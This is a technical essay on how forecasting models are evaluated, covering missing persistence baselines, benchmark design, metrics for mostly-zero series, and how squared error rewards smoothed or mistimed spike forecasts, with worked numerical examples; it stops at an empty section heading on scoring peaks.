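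### The missing baseline in exchange-rate forecasting

Some researchers have left out the baseline altogether, a failure that scaling would not have fixed. In 2021 Wu and colleagues introduced Autoformer, a neural network for long-term forecasting, and tested it on daily exchange rates among other data. They compared it with other complex models but not with persistence. Hewamalage and colleagues added persistence under the same test conditions and reran Autoformer.

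| Horizon (days) | MSE of persistence | MSE of Autoformer, rerun | MSE of Autoformer, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.078 | 0.149 | 0.197 |
| 192 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.300 |
| 336 | 0.287 | 0.460 | 0.509 |
| 720 | 0.817 | 1.552 | 1.447 |

Persistence, which forecasts a flat line at the last observed value, had the lowest error at every horizon. In the rerun, Autoformer's skill was −0.91 at 96 days and −0.90 at 720 days. Autoformer also needed hours of computing or a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

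A later model, FiLM, seemed to beat persistence at the longest horizon, with a published MSE of 0.727 against 0.817. Hewamalage and colleagues tried five times to reproduce this with the published code, averaging the results from five random starting points each time. Their MSEs ranged from 1.100 to 1.491, all worse than persistence, and they concluded that the original result was most likely due to chance. A difference between the published code and the settings used for the paper could also explain the gap. Hewamalage and colleagues list eight more papers from 2022 that used the same exchange rates without the persistence baseline.

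Persistence isn't always the right baseline either. Informer, another neural network, won an outstanding paper award at the AAAI conference in 2021 after it beat several rivals on electricity data with strong daily patterns. The statistical model in the comparison, a version of ARIMA, could not represent seasonal patterns. When Hewamalage and colleagues used a version that could, its MSE was 0.140 on hourly transformer temperatures, about half of Informer's 0.269. On electricity consumption, its MSE was 0.433, compared with Informer's 0.582.

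### Baselines and scaling in 2026

Some recent benchmarks include the baseline in the score. In TIME, released in February 2026, Qiao and colleagues test 12 pretrained models on 98 tasks, each with one dataset and one horizon. Earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used the 50 datasets, so the models are less likely to have been trained on them. Qiao and colleagues divide a model's MASE on each task by that of seasonal persistence and take the geometric mean of the 98 ratios. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as the baseline, on average, on the test data.

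All 12 models beat seasonal persistence overall. Amazon's Chronos-2 did best, scoring 0.662, followed by Google's TimesFM 2.5 at 0.669. An early version of Salesforce's Moirai did worst, at 0.826. But some models did worse than seasonal persistence on individual datasets. On coastal water measurements taken every 15 minutes, Moirai scored 1.258, while TimesFM 2.5 scored 0.547.

These scores may overstate the models' skill on series that behave like a random walk. Seasonal persistence repeats an older value than plain persistence does, so it is easier to beat on such series. Qiao and colleagues found that most models gained more on series without a stable level, and they attribute this partly to the baseline being weaker there. They also screened the data. A program flagged series that looked like pure noise or whose five most common values made up at least half the readings, and people then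 decided what to remove. The results may therefore be of little use for judging forecasts of a sensor that reads zero most of the time.

How a benchmark combines its results can also change the ranking of the models. When Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual variables instead of tasks, some models changed rank. The researchers consider the best level of averaging an open question.

Scaling can also affect a comparison before anyone computes a score, because researchers usually transform the data before giving them to a model. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, October 2026) tested how much this matters by running 11 models on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition, a successor to the 1982 contest, with 16 combinations of four transformations. One transformation was standard scaling, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard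 deviation. Another was differencing, which replaces each reading with its change from the previous one. The table gives the MASE of six of the models.

| Model | Standard scaling only | Differencing and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 2.18 | 2.34 |
| Chronos-2, trained on synthetic data | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | 2.66 | 3.04 |
| XGBoost, based on decision trees | 3.71 | 2.16 |
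| Basic neural network | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| Informer | 5.51 | 2.25 |

With standard scaling alone, exponential smoothing ranked first of the 11 models and Informer last. When the data were also differenced, exponential smoothing fell to seventh, Informer rose to fifth, and the basic neural network rose from a tie for ninth to fourth. Padilha and colleagues examined five other benchmarks, published between 2021 and 2025, that either scale the data or leave them unchanged. None compares different ways of removing trends and seasons, which favours models with built-in steps for removing them.

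Differencing probably helps because the model then forecasts only changes, which the program adds to the last known value. If the model has learned nothing and forecasts a change of zero, the result is persistence. A model without differencing has to learn persistence from the data.

Padilha and colleagues also report that choosing the best combination separately for each series reduces the error by about 27% to 87%, depending on the model. Those figures are an upper limit because the combinations are chosen in hindsight. Picking the best of 16 results for each series would lower the average error even if the transformations differed only by luck. The changes in the table are better evidence because each column shows the same treatment applied to every series. The exact ranking of the models is not very reliable, since Padilha and colleagues took the model settings from earlier work instead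 of tuning them.

The same study also compares a pretrained model with much simpler ones. Without any transformation, Chronos-2 had a MASE of 2.29, slightly worse than two classical methods, exponential smoothing (2.25) and Theta (2.22). With the best single treatment for each model, Chronos-2 led with 2.09, about 4% below exponential smoothing's 2.18. In TIME, the standard version of Chronos-2 had errors about a third smaller than seasonal persistence, which repeats the last season. The data and model versions differ, so the two margins are not directly comparable, but a good classical method is clearly a harder test than seasonal persistence. The 11 models in the MASE comparison did not include persistence, and we can't tell from a MASE of 2.09 whether Chronos-2 would have beaten it, because the forecasts reach 8 to 48 steps ahead and MASE's denominator covers only one.

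## Series that are mostly zero

Many sensors and counters read zero most of the time. A rain gauge records nothing on dry days, an error log stays empty while the software works, and an air force can go months without needing a particular spare part. Statisticians call such series zero-inflated, and inventory managers call them intermittent demand. People usually want a forecast because of the few readings above zero, but these are so rare that a forecast can miss every one and still score well.

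### What a zero can mean

A zero from a rain gauge may mean that no rain fell, that the gauge lost power and the software filled the gap with a zero, or that less rain fell than the gauge can detect. Many gauges collect rain in a small bucket that tips when full, so a light shower can leave the reading at zero.

How to score a recorded zero depends on its cause. If nothing happened, zero is the true value, so the error counts like any other. If the gauge failed, nobody knows the true value, and the evaluator should leave that time out. Otherwise a model that correctly forecast 5 mm of rain gets an error of 5 mm, while one that forecast a dry day gets a perfect score. If the rain was below the detection limit, the true value is between zero and the limit, so any point forecast in that range should count as correct. For a probabilistic forecast, the evaluator can score the probability it gave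 to that range.

Many of the zeros in a public dataset can be false. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested how well models predict events in five sparse datasets. In the dataset of daily Wikipedia page views, 68% of the zeros were missing records. In the dataset of daily grocery sales, a zero could mean that the shop had run out of the product, so the number of customers who wanted it is unknown.

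The missing records seem to have affected the results. On the Wikipedia data, decision trees trained on the raw page views beat classifiers built on large pretrained models by 0.115, on a scale where 0 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. On the parts of the data without missing values, the gap was 0.039. The trees may have partly learned to predict when records would be missing.

### Two forecasts that never change

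Suppose a sensor takes twenty readings. It reads 10 at times 6 and 14 and zero at the other eighteen, so its average is 1. Here are the scores of two constant forecasts:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| Always 1 | 3.00 | 1.80 |

The all-zero forecast is off by 10 twice, so its squared errors add up to 200. The forecast of 1 is off by 9 twice and by 1 eighteen times, for a total of 180. It has the lower RMSE because 1 is the mean of the readings, while the all-zero forecast has the lower MAE because zero is the median. Neither forecast predicts when the sensor will read 10.

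More generally, suppose a share p of the readings equal h and the rest are zero. The mean is then ph, and the MSE of forecasting the mean is the variance of the readings:

MSE of the all-zero forecast = ph²

MSE of the mean forecast = p(1 − p)h²

The RMSE of the mean forecast is √(1 − p) times that of the all-zero forecast, regardless of the size of the events. It is about 5% lower if one reading in ten is an event, and 0.5% lower if one in a hundred is. The MAE is ph for the all-zero forecast and 2p(1 − p)h for the mean forecast, so when events are rare the mean forecast has almost twice the MAE.

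Someone who picks a model by MAE can therefore choose one that always forecasts zero. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend RMSE for intermittent series for this reason. RMSE is the better choice, but a flat line at the mean also gets a fairly good RMSE. When events are rare, that line beats an all-zero forecast by so little that a reader could easily mistake the difference for noise.

In *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) found the same problem with MAE in simulations of spare-parts demand. They compared the all-zero forecast with exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent readings more weight, and with a variant of Croston's method, a standard technique for intermittent demand. Croston's method keeps running averages of the size of each demand and the gap between demands, then divides the first by the second.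 If the average size is 10 and the average gap is eight steps, it forecasts 1.25 at every step until the next demand.

In one simulation, demand occurred in a fifth of the periods and varied widely in size. The all-zero forecast had a much lower MAE than Croston's method (0.77 against 1.23) but a higher MSE (7.36 against 6.83).

The ranking by MSE looks correct in a simulation that Prestwich and colleagues cite as evidence that MSE, too, is unreliable. Demand in the simulation was either 0 or 1 and came in streaks, with each period having a 70% chance of repeating the one before. Exponential smoothing had a lower MSE than Croston's method, which they had assumed from the start should always come first. But recent values did help to predict the next one, and exponential smoothing picked up some of that information. Its MSE was 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting the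 true long-run average.

### Where percentage and scaled errors fail

MAPE divides each error by the true value, which is zero at eighteen of the twenty times in the example. Prestwich and colleagues point out that many commercial programs still report a MAPE by skipping the zeros. That leaves two readings, both 10, so a constant forecast of 10 gets a perfect MAPE of 0% despite eighteen false alarms.

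A "symmetric" version, sMAPE, divides the error by the average of the forecast and the true value. If the true value is zero, every nonzero forecast gets the maximum score of 200%, so a forecast of 0.01 scores as badly as one of 1,000. If the forecast is also zero, and therefore exactly right, the score is undefined.

In *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, Hyndman (2006) recommended MASE for intermittent series. MASE usually gives a finite value, but the value can be misleading.

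If the training data are identical to the twenty readings, one-step persistence misses each event by 10 when it starts and by another 10 when it ends. Its absolute errors add up to 40 over 19 steps, an average of 2.11, which is the denominator of MASE. The all-zero forecast has an MAE of 1.00 and therefore a MASE of 0.475, so its error seems to be less than half that of persistence. But the last training reading is zero, so a persistence forecast made at that point for all twenty steps would also be all zeros and have the same MAE.

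*Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) cites Kolassa's 2016 argument that MASE is unsuitable for intermittent demand because zero is often the best forecast on any metric based on absolute errors. The M5 competition, which included many intermittent series, used RMSSE instead. In the example, the constant forecast of 1, which is the mean, has an RMSSE of 0.65 and ranks ahead of the all-zero forecast at 0.69, but both again seem to beat persistence comfortably.

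Neither metric works if the training data are all zeros, which is plausible when events are rare. If each reading independently has a 1% chance of being an event, a training set of 100 readings has a 37% chance of containing none.

Metrics that take a geometric mean of the errors at each time have the opposite problem. *Reframing demand forecasting* (2021) describes one that an earlier comparison had found to behave well on irregular demand. Teunter and Duncan pointed out in 2009 that an all-zero forecast would get an error of zero on this metric. A geometric mean multiplies the errors together, so a single error of zero makes the result zero, and the all-zero forecast in the example is exactly right at eighteen time points.

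Morlidge (2015), in *Measuring the Quality of Intermittent-Demand Forecasts*, warns that many software applications use the common metrics to select a forecasting method despite these faults, and that a poor choice can harm stock management.

### Scoring the chance of an event

One remedy is to forecast the chance of a reading above zero separately from its size. For a series that never goes negative, the mean is the product of the two:

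E(Y) = P(Y > 0) × E(Y | Y > 0)

A mean of 1 could come from a 10% chance of 10 or a 50% chance of 2. An engineer who has to visit the site after an event of any size needs to know the chance of one. Some statistical models have a separate part for zeros. A hurdle model uses one part for whether the reading is zero and another for the size of the positive readings. A zero-inflated model mixes an ordinary count distribution with an extra share of zeros, so a zero can come from either part.

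The Brier score measures the accuracy of the forecast chances:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability of an event at time i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, a forecaster who always gives a 0% chance scores 0.10, and one who always gives 10% scores 0.09. Suppose a third forecaster knows roughly when events are coming, and gives a 50% chance at times 5, 6, 13 and 14 and 0% at all other times. That forecaster is off by 0.5 four times and exactly right otherwise, for a score of 0.05.

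The Brier score needs a baseline as much as RMSE does. If one reading in a hundred is an event, a forecaster who always gives an event zero probability scores 0.01, which looks excellent. The usual baseline is a constant forecast equal to the long-run frequency of events. In the earlier example that frequency is 10%, so the baseline scores 0.09. The third forecaster scores 0.05, which gives a skill of 1 − 0.05/0.09, or 0.44.

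Both events in the example have the same size, so the Brier score is the MSE of the mean forecasts divided by 100. The two scores are no longer proportional when sizes vary. If the reading at time 14 had been 100, that event would have dominated the RMSE but left the Brier score unchanged.

The evaluator can then score the size forecasts at the times when events occurred, provided they are forecasts of how large an event would be if it happened. Scoring ordinary forecasts only at those times would bring back the flaw in the MAPE that skips zeros, and the constant forecast of 10 would again score best.

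### Scoring a whole distribution

Someone stocking spare parts may want to know how many will be enough 95% of the time. That number is the 95% quantile of the predictive distribution. For a forecast ŷ of quantile q, the quantile loss is

2q(y − ŷ) if the true value y is at or above the forecast

2(1 − q)(ŷ − y) if it is below

When q is 0.5, the loss is the absolute error. When q is 0.95, a forecast that is one unit too low adds 19 times as much loss as one that is one unit too high. In the example, the all-zero forecast is too low by 10 twice, so its average loss at 95% is 2 × 0.95 × 10 × 2/20, or 1.90. A constant forecast of 10 is too high by 10 eighteen times, but its average loss is 0.90, so it is the better forecast for someone who badly wants to avoid a shortage.

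The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all the quantiles at once. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the reading will be x or lower. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at least as large as the true value and 0 otherwise. This amounts to calculating a Brier score for the event "the reading is x or lower" and adding up the results over every possible x. It also equals the quantile loss averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1. For a point forecast, it reduces to the absolute error.

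A forecast might give a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 10 at every time. Between 0 and 10, F(x) is then 0.9. If the true reading is 0, the squared gap is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, over a range of 10, so the CRPS is 0.1. If the true reading is 10, the squared gap is 0.9², or 0.81, over the same range, so the CRPS is 8.1. The average CRPS over the twenty readings is (18 × 0.1 + 2 × 8.1)/20, or 0.90.

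The next table compares this forecast with the all-zero forecast and that of the forecaster who has some idea of the timing. RMSE uses the mean of each distribution and MAE uses the median.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | Brier score | Quantile loss at 95% | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Always a 10% chance of 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
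| A 50% chance of 10 at times 5, 6, 13 and 14, otherwise certain of 0 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

MAE gives all three forecasts the same score. (Zero is still a median when the odds are even.) All the other metrics, including RMSE, rank them correctly, so a forecast can reflect some knowledge of the timing without being probabilistic. But only a probabilistic forecast can distinguish a small chance of a large event from a large chance of a small one. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) goes further and treats the full distribution as the forecast and any single number as only a summary of it.

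For stocks of parts, the evaluator could also score a forecast by the costs it would lead to. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (Martin, Spitzer and Kühl, 2020) treats each forecast as a delivery to an imaginary warehouse and adds up the costs of storing parts too long and of keeping customers waiting. The evaluator has to decide how much worse a shortage is than a surplus, which is harder than computing an RMSE, but a quantile forecast requires much the same decision.

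### How models compare on intermittent series

*Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) used quantile loss to compare models on more than 40,000 series of sales and spare-parts demand from five datasets. Some models were trained on one series at a time and others on a whole dataset. The most accurate overall was TiDE, a fairly small neural network trained on whole datasets. Larger networks such as Autoformer generally took longer to run and were less accurate.

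The team also tried different predictive distributions, including the Tweedie distribution, which has a lump of probability at zero and a long upper tail. With TiDE, it gave a lower loss at the 99% quantile than the more common negative binomial distribution on all five datasets. On the largest dataset, the RMSSE was practically the same with either distribution, so squared error alone would not have shown the improvement.

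The British Royal Air Force's spare-parts records are closest to the twenty-reading example, with demand for a part occurring about once every ten months on average. Damato and colleagues used 5,000 of these parts to test five models that each learn from one series at a time. They divided each quantile loss by a typical loss on the training data.

| Model | RMSSE | Scaled loss at 50% | Scaled loss at 99% |
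|---|---|---|---|
| Past quantiles | 0.61 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| iETS | 0.62 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| GAS-NB | 0.80 | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| TweedieGP | 0.61 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| Markov Walk | 0.61 | 1.25 | 3.36 |

Four of the five models have almost the same RMSSE, but at the 99% quantile the worst of those four has a loss 60% higher than the best. "Past quantiles" takes the quantiles from each part's history and forecasts the same distribution for every future month, so it contains no information about when a part will be needed. Its loss at the 99% quantile was still within 1% of the best, and its RMSSE was better than TiDE's. Either the timing of these demands is close to unpredictable or none of the models had learned to predict it. Damato and colleagues did not test pretrained models, and results on sales and spare parts may not apply to sensor data.

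Schoess and von Wangenheim tested pretrained models only on whether they could predict when events would happen. They used point forecasts from 12 models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, to rank the times in each window of 64 future readings from the highest forecast to the lowest, then checked whether the events came near the top. The reference was a simple seasonal pattern or a steady slope, whichever had worked better on separate data. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, no model beat the reference by more than 0.031 on any dataset.

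Part of the problem may be that seven of the 12 models report the median as their point forecast, and the median is zero whenever the chance of an event is below 50%. A median forecast therefore can't distinguish a time with a 1% chance from one with a 49% chance. On four of the datasets, these models' forecasts stayed close to zero throughout the window in 11% to 54% of cases, although every window contained at least one event. But the other five models rarely forecast values that close to zero, and they did no better at ranking the times.

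Averaging each model's predicted quantiles, instead of taking the middle one, raised the largest gain from 0.031 to 0.057. Schoess and von Wangenheim also trained simple classifiers to predict events from the internal representations of six of the models. The classifiers ranked events better than the model's own point forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. Some of this improvement came from training on events, since classifiers trained on the representations of untrained copies of the same networks also beat the point forecasts in half of the comparisons. On the sparsest dataset, daily purchases by Amazon customers, nothing they tried did much better than a random order.

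### Near-constant series in the BOOM benchmark

In 2025 Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, released BOOM, a benchmark of its own monitoring data. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has about 350 million readings of quantities such as memory use, failed requests and response times. Many of the series are flat with occasional spikes, but Schoess and von Wangenheim found that only 1.6% of BOOM's forecast windows were at least 40% zeros, compared with 24% in GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark.

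Cohen and colleagues filled in missing counts with zeros, assuming that nothing had happened, and filled gaps in other measurements by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring readings. The assumption about counts is reasonable if a program reports only when it has something to count, but wrong if the program had crashed.

BOOM's main scores are MASE and CRPS, each divided by the score of seasonal persistence. That score can be zero on a flat series, which makes the division impossible. Cohen and colleagues therefore moved a group of series to a separate set if seasonal persistence had zero error in its training data or in any test window, and scored that set with plain MAE and undivided CRPS. A model could still have zero error on the remaining series, which would make its geometric mean zero, so they added 0.00001 to each score before averaging.

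All ten pretrained models had an MAE between 0.000 and 0.014 on the near-constant set, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that the models handle these cases trivially. The CRPS varied more, from 0.003 for a version of Moirai to 0.091 for TimesFM 2.0. Datadog's own model, Toto, scored 0.025, apparently because it gave some flat series too wide a range of values. The team suggests that wider ranges might be useful for detecting anomalies, where overconfident forecasts cause false alarms. However, the low MAEs are weak evidence of skill, because a flat line would also get a very low MAE on a series that almost never moves, even if it missed the rare spike.

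In the main set, the choice of score mattered a lot for counts of events. Time-MoE, another pretrained model, had the best MASE on these series, 0.652 against 0.687 for Toto, but its CRPS was second-worst of the ten models, 0.651 against Toto's 0.317. According to *Toto 2.0* (2026), Datadog's new version of Toto does better on BOOM with 22 million parameters than the original did with 151 million.

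BOOM also excludes series that were constant throughout the history and then changed scale abnormally in the test period. Cohen and colleagues removed them because no model could forecast them meaningfully. That is fair to the models, but the benchmark may therefore lack counters that were always zero before their first large burst of errors, and such series matter a great deal in monitoring.

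## Spikes, mistimed peaks and the reward for smoothing

On a series with spikes, a few readings can largely determine the RMSE. Suppose a forecast misses by 1 at 999 time steps and by 100 at one. The squared errors add up to 10,999, of which the large miss contributes 91%, and the RMSE is 3.32. Halving the other 999 errors would lower the RMSE only to 3.20, while cutting the large one from 100 to 90 would lower it to 3.02. The MAE is 1.10, and the large miss contributes only 9% of it.

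A real surge should count this heavily, but a sensor fault should be excluded. To tell them apart, the evaluator should check maintenance records or neighbouring sensors before looking at any forecasts. Dropping the readings a model missed most badly would improve almost any model's score.

Large benchmarks have too many readings for this and rely on automatic filters. In TIME, Qiao and colleagues replace a reading with the last valid one if it lies more than nine interquartile ranges from the median of the readings around it. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the readings. They set the limit that wide to keep genuine spikes and remove technical errors. But such a rule can fail on a series that is mostly zero. In the earlier example of twenty readings, with a 10 at times 6 and 14 and zeros elsewhere, the interquartile range is zero, so the rule would replace both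 spikes with zeros.

### A spike one step late

The same twenty readings can show what happens when a forecast has the right spikes at the wrong time.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes of 5 at the right times | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Always 1 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Always 0 | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| Spikes of 5, one step late | 3.54 | 1.50 |
| Spikes of 10, one step late | 4.47 | 2.00 |

The forecast in the last row has the right number of spikes at the right height, but places each one step late. It has the worst score in the table on both metrics, much worse than a forecast with no spikes. Each late spike causes two errors of 10, one when the true spike occurs and one a step later when the forecast spike does, which forecasters call the double penalty. A forecast with no spikes has only the first error.

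Neither metric improves when a mistimed spike is closer to the true one. Spikes forecast five steps late would also have an RMSE of 4.47. Among the late forecasts, those with smaller spikes score better.

The double penalty is a particular problem for forecasts of a single home's electricity use, which jumps whenever someone turns on an oven. Haben, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting*, warned that RMSE and percentage errors may be uninformative for such data. Adding together the electricity use of several homes helps because their jumps happen at different times. In the Irish data plotted in the review, the total is fairly smooth beyond about 100 households, but a feeder, the cable that supplies a street or two, serves about 50 on average. Haben and colleagues thought the double penalty probably also affects small feeders, but found that nobody had investigated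 it.

### Why squared error rewards smoothing

A forecaster who knows that a spike is coming, but not exactly when, can lower the expected squared error by forecasting a smaller one. Suppose a spike of height h is certain to occur, and the forecaster's best guess at the time step is right with probability q. A forecast spike of height a at that step has a squared error of (h − a)² if the guess is right, and h² + a² if it is wrong. The expected total is

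q(h − a)² + (1 − q)(h² + a²) = h² − 2qah + a²

The expected total squared error is lowest when the forecast spike has height a = qh, where h is the true spike's height and q is the probability that the guessed time is right. If h is 10 and q is one half, the best height is 5, with an expected total of 75. A full-height spike has an expected total of 100, the same as forecasting no spike. If the guess is right less than half the time, a full-height spike does worse than no spike.

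If the spike could otherwise come only at the next step, forecasting 5 at both steps lowers the total to 50. This is the mean forecast, which squared error is supposed to reward. But the forecast curve never rises above 5, although the reading is certain to reach 10. Someone who uses the curve to find the day's maximum and choose a cable will choose one half as strong as needed.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a more general version of the argument. Let the truth Y have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Let the forecast X also have a mean of zero, with a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the truth. Then

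E(X − Y)² = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY) = s² + 1 − 2sρ

which is the spike formula with h = 1, s in place of a and ρ in place of q. It can also take the form

(s − ρ)² + 1 − ρ²

The second part does not depend on s, so the MSE is lowest when s = ρ. Unless the correlation is perfect, the forecast with the lowest MSE varies less than the true series.

With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the truth has an MSE of 0.80. Smoothing that forecast by multiplying every value by 0.6 adds no information, but it lowers the MSE by 20%, to 0.64. When the correlation is below 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the truth has a higher MSE than a flat line at the mean, whose MSE is 1.

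A lower RMSE can therefore mean that a model's forecasts contain more information about the future or only that they are smoother. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can find the multiplier that minimizes each model's MSE on separate data, scale the model's forecasts by it, and compare the scaled forecasts on the test data. In the formula, each model's MSE then becomes 1 − ρ², so the model with the higher correlation has the lower error. Google DeepMind made a similar check on its weather model, GraphCast, by blurring forecasts by the best amount before comparing them.

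### Smoothing in practice

The spiky series on which TimesFM 2.5 scored well in TIME contains readings taken every five minutes from a train's air compressor. The model forecast a smooth curve that missed the spikes, but its MAE was 1.12 and its MASE was 0.662. Qiao and colleagues attribute the smooth curve to the model minimizing its average error. On all the compressor data, the model's MASE was 26% lower than seasonal persistence's, so it was not a poor forecaster by the benchmark's standards.

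Qiao and colleagues report that pretrained models often forecast nearly constant lines on highly variable series. These forecasts can score competitively even on CRPS, which measures the quality of the whole predicted distribution, so scores alone can't show whether a model has learned how the series behaves or has defaulted to a safe average. A smooth forecast can also be reasonable. TimesFM 2.5 produced a smooth line on a series of processor loads, apparently because the fluctuations were noise. On Finnish road traffic, a plot of the whole record seemed to show dense spikes, but a closer view showed a regular pattern, which the model forecast well.

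Subich and colleagues tested whether changing the training metric would remove the smoothing. GraphCast learned to forecast weather maps by minimizing squared error. A weather map is a sum of patterns, from waves thousands of kilometres long to small storms, and its MSE is the sum of the errors at each size. Small patterns are harder to predict, so the formula implies that training will shrink them most. As a coarser version of GraphCast trained, the strength of its predicted temperature patterns about 400 km long, relative to the truth, did closely follow their correlation with the truth.

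For patterns of one size, the MSE splits into an error in strength and an error from imperfect correlation:

MSE = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − ρ)

A model can reduce the second term by reducing s, which is why smoothing pays. Subich and colleagues replaced the s in that term with the larger of s² and 1:

adjusted MSE = (s − 1)² + 2 max(s², 1)(1 − ρ)

Making s smaller than 1 now only increases the error. With a correlation of 0.6, the realistic forecast still scores 0.80, but the smoothed forecast's score rises from 0.64 to 0.96.

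They retrained GraphCast with this metric, which took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the true variation, measured as energy, in patterns 1,250 km long, and more in smaller ones. The retrained model no longer lost variation in this way. Its long forecasts instead had too much variation in patterns smaller than 160 km, so the team took 160 km as its effective resolution. The 1,250 km and 160 km figures therefore use different definitions of resolution.

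Adding realistic-looking noise would also restore variation, so the team checked whether the forecasts were useful. Both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original model made the storm unrealistically weak. For tropical cyclones in summer 2022, the two models had equivalent position errors, and the retrained model removed the original's extra bias towards weak storms. The team also grouped forecasts of the same moment that had started at different times. The retrained model's groups had a better CRPS, but the RMSE of their averages hardly changed, so RMSE alone would have missed most of the improvement.

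### Metrics that allow small timing errors

Another approach is to keep the forecasts and change the score. Stephen Haben and colleagues introduced the adjusted p-norm error in 2014 for household electricity. It lets the evaluator rearrange the forecast values before comparing them with the truth, as long as no value moves more than w steps:

adjusted error = min over allowed rearrangements of (Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

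They recommended p = 4, which makes large errors count even more than squaring does, and w = 3 for half-hourly data.

With p = 4 and w = 1, the forecast of full-height spikes one step late has an adjusted error of zero on the twenty readings. Half-height spikes at the right times have 5.95, and the all-zero forecast has 11.89. The late spikes therefore have the best adjusted error of the three, despite having the highest RMSE. If the spikes are two steps late, the adjusted error jumps to 14.14, the full double penalty, because they can't move far enough.

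Dynamic time warping is more flexible. Speech researchers developed it to match recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds. It pairs every true reading with one or more forecast values, and every forecast value with one or more true readings, always moving forward in time. If D(i, j) is the lowest cost of pairing the first i readings with the first j forecast values, then

D(i, j) = |yᵢ − ŷⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

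For n readings, the score is D(n, n). One zero in either series can pair with many zeros in the other, so the method can stretch a quiet period without penalty. On the twenty readings, forecast spikes of 10 at times 2 and 19 would get a perfect score, although the true spikes are at 6 and 14. Evaluators can limit this by capping how far apart in time two paired values may be. The method can also stretch a spike, so a forecast that stays at 10 for five steps pairs perfectly with a true spike that lasts one step.

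Using these metrics means assuming that a small timing error does little harm. That may be true for someone charging a battery before the evening peak, who can start an hour early. But an alarm that sounds one step after a pressure surge may be useless, even if it reports the height of the surge accurately. Both metrics treat early and late forecasts alike. Persistence, forecasting one step ahead, produces the same late forecast as in the example. Allowing a timing error of one step therefore gives a perfect score to a method that never forecasts a spike before it happens.

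An evaluator can instead score timing separately. The BigDEAL Challenge, a 2022 contest with 78 teams, did this for each day's peak in electricity demand (Rubattu, Maroni and Corani, 2023, *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting*). The first score was the percentage error in the peak's size, regardless of timing. The second was a timing penalty of 1 point for a peak one hour off, 4 for two hours, 6 for three, 8 for four and 10 for anything more. The third tested the curve's shape. The organizers divided the forecast and true curves by their own peaks, then added up the differences over the five hours around the true peak. Forecast users can then decide how much each kind of error matters.

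### A benchmark with the adjusted error

Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting*, used the adjusted error alongside MAE and MSE on more than 300 homes in Germany and Britain. They had hourly data, so they allowed a shift of one hour. These are some of their results for 20 British homes, after rescaling each home's demand to a common spread:

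| Forecast | MAE | MSE | Adjusted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE | 0.566 | 0.845 | 1.881 |
| Sundial | 0.529 | 0.827 | 1.888 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.528 | 0.880 | 1.932 |
| Seasonal average | 0.577 | 0.982 | 1.965 |
| Persistence | 0.733 | 1.280 | 2.060 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.635 | 1.171 | 2.117 |

The seasonal average repeats each hour's recent average, and the other forecasts apart from persistence come from neural networks. Meyer and colleagues suggest that Time-MoE and Sundial lead on the adjusted error because they predict peaks more readily but sometimes place them an hour off. The table supports this only weakly, because the same two models also have the lowest MSE, which makes no allowance for mistimed peaks. They may simply be better forecasters on any metric that gives large errors extra weight.

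It is stranger that persistence, here a flat line at the last known value, beats the Temporal Fusion Transformer on a metric meant to give credit for peaks. The fourth power may be part of the reason. On the twenty readings, the best flat line for p = 4 is at about 3.2, far above the mean of 1, because the high readings dominate the score. A flat line that happens to be high can therefore do fairly well. Since the adjusted error differs from MSE in both its power and its timing allowance, we can't tell from a model's rank which one made the difference. Also reporting the error with w = 0 would separate the two effects.

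### Scoring only the peaks

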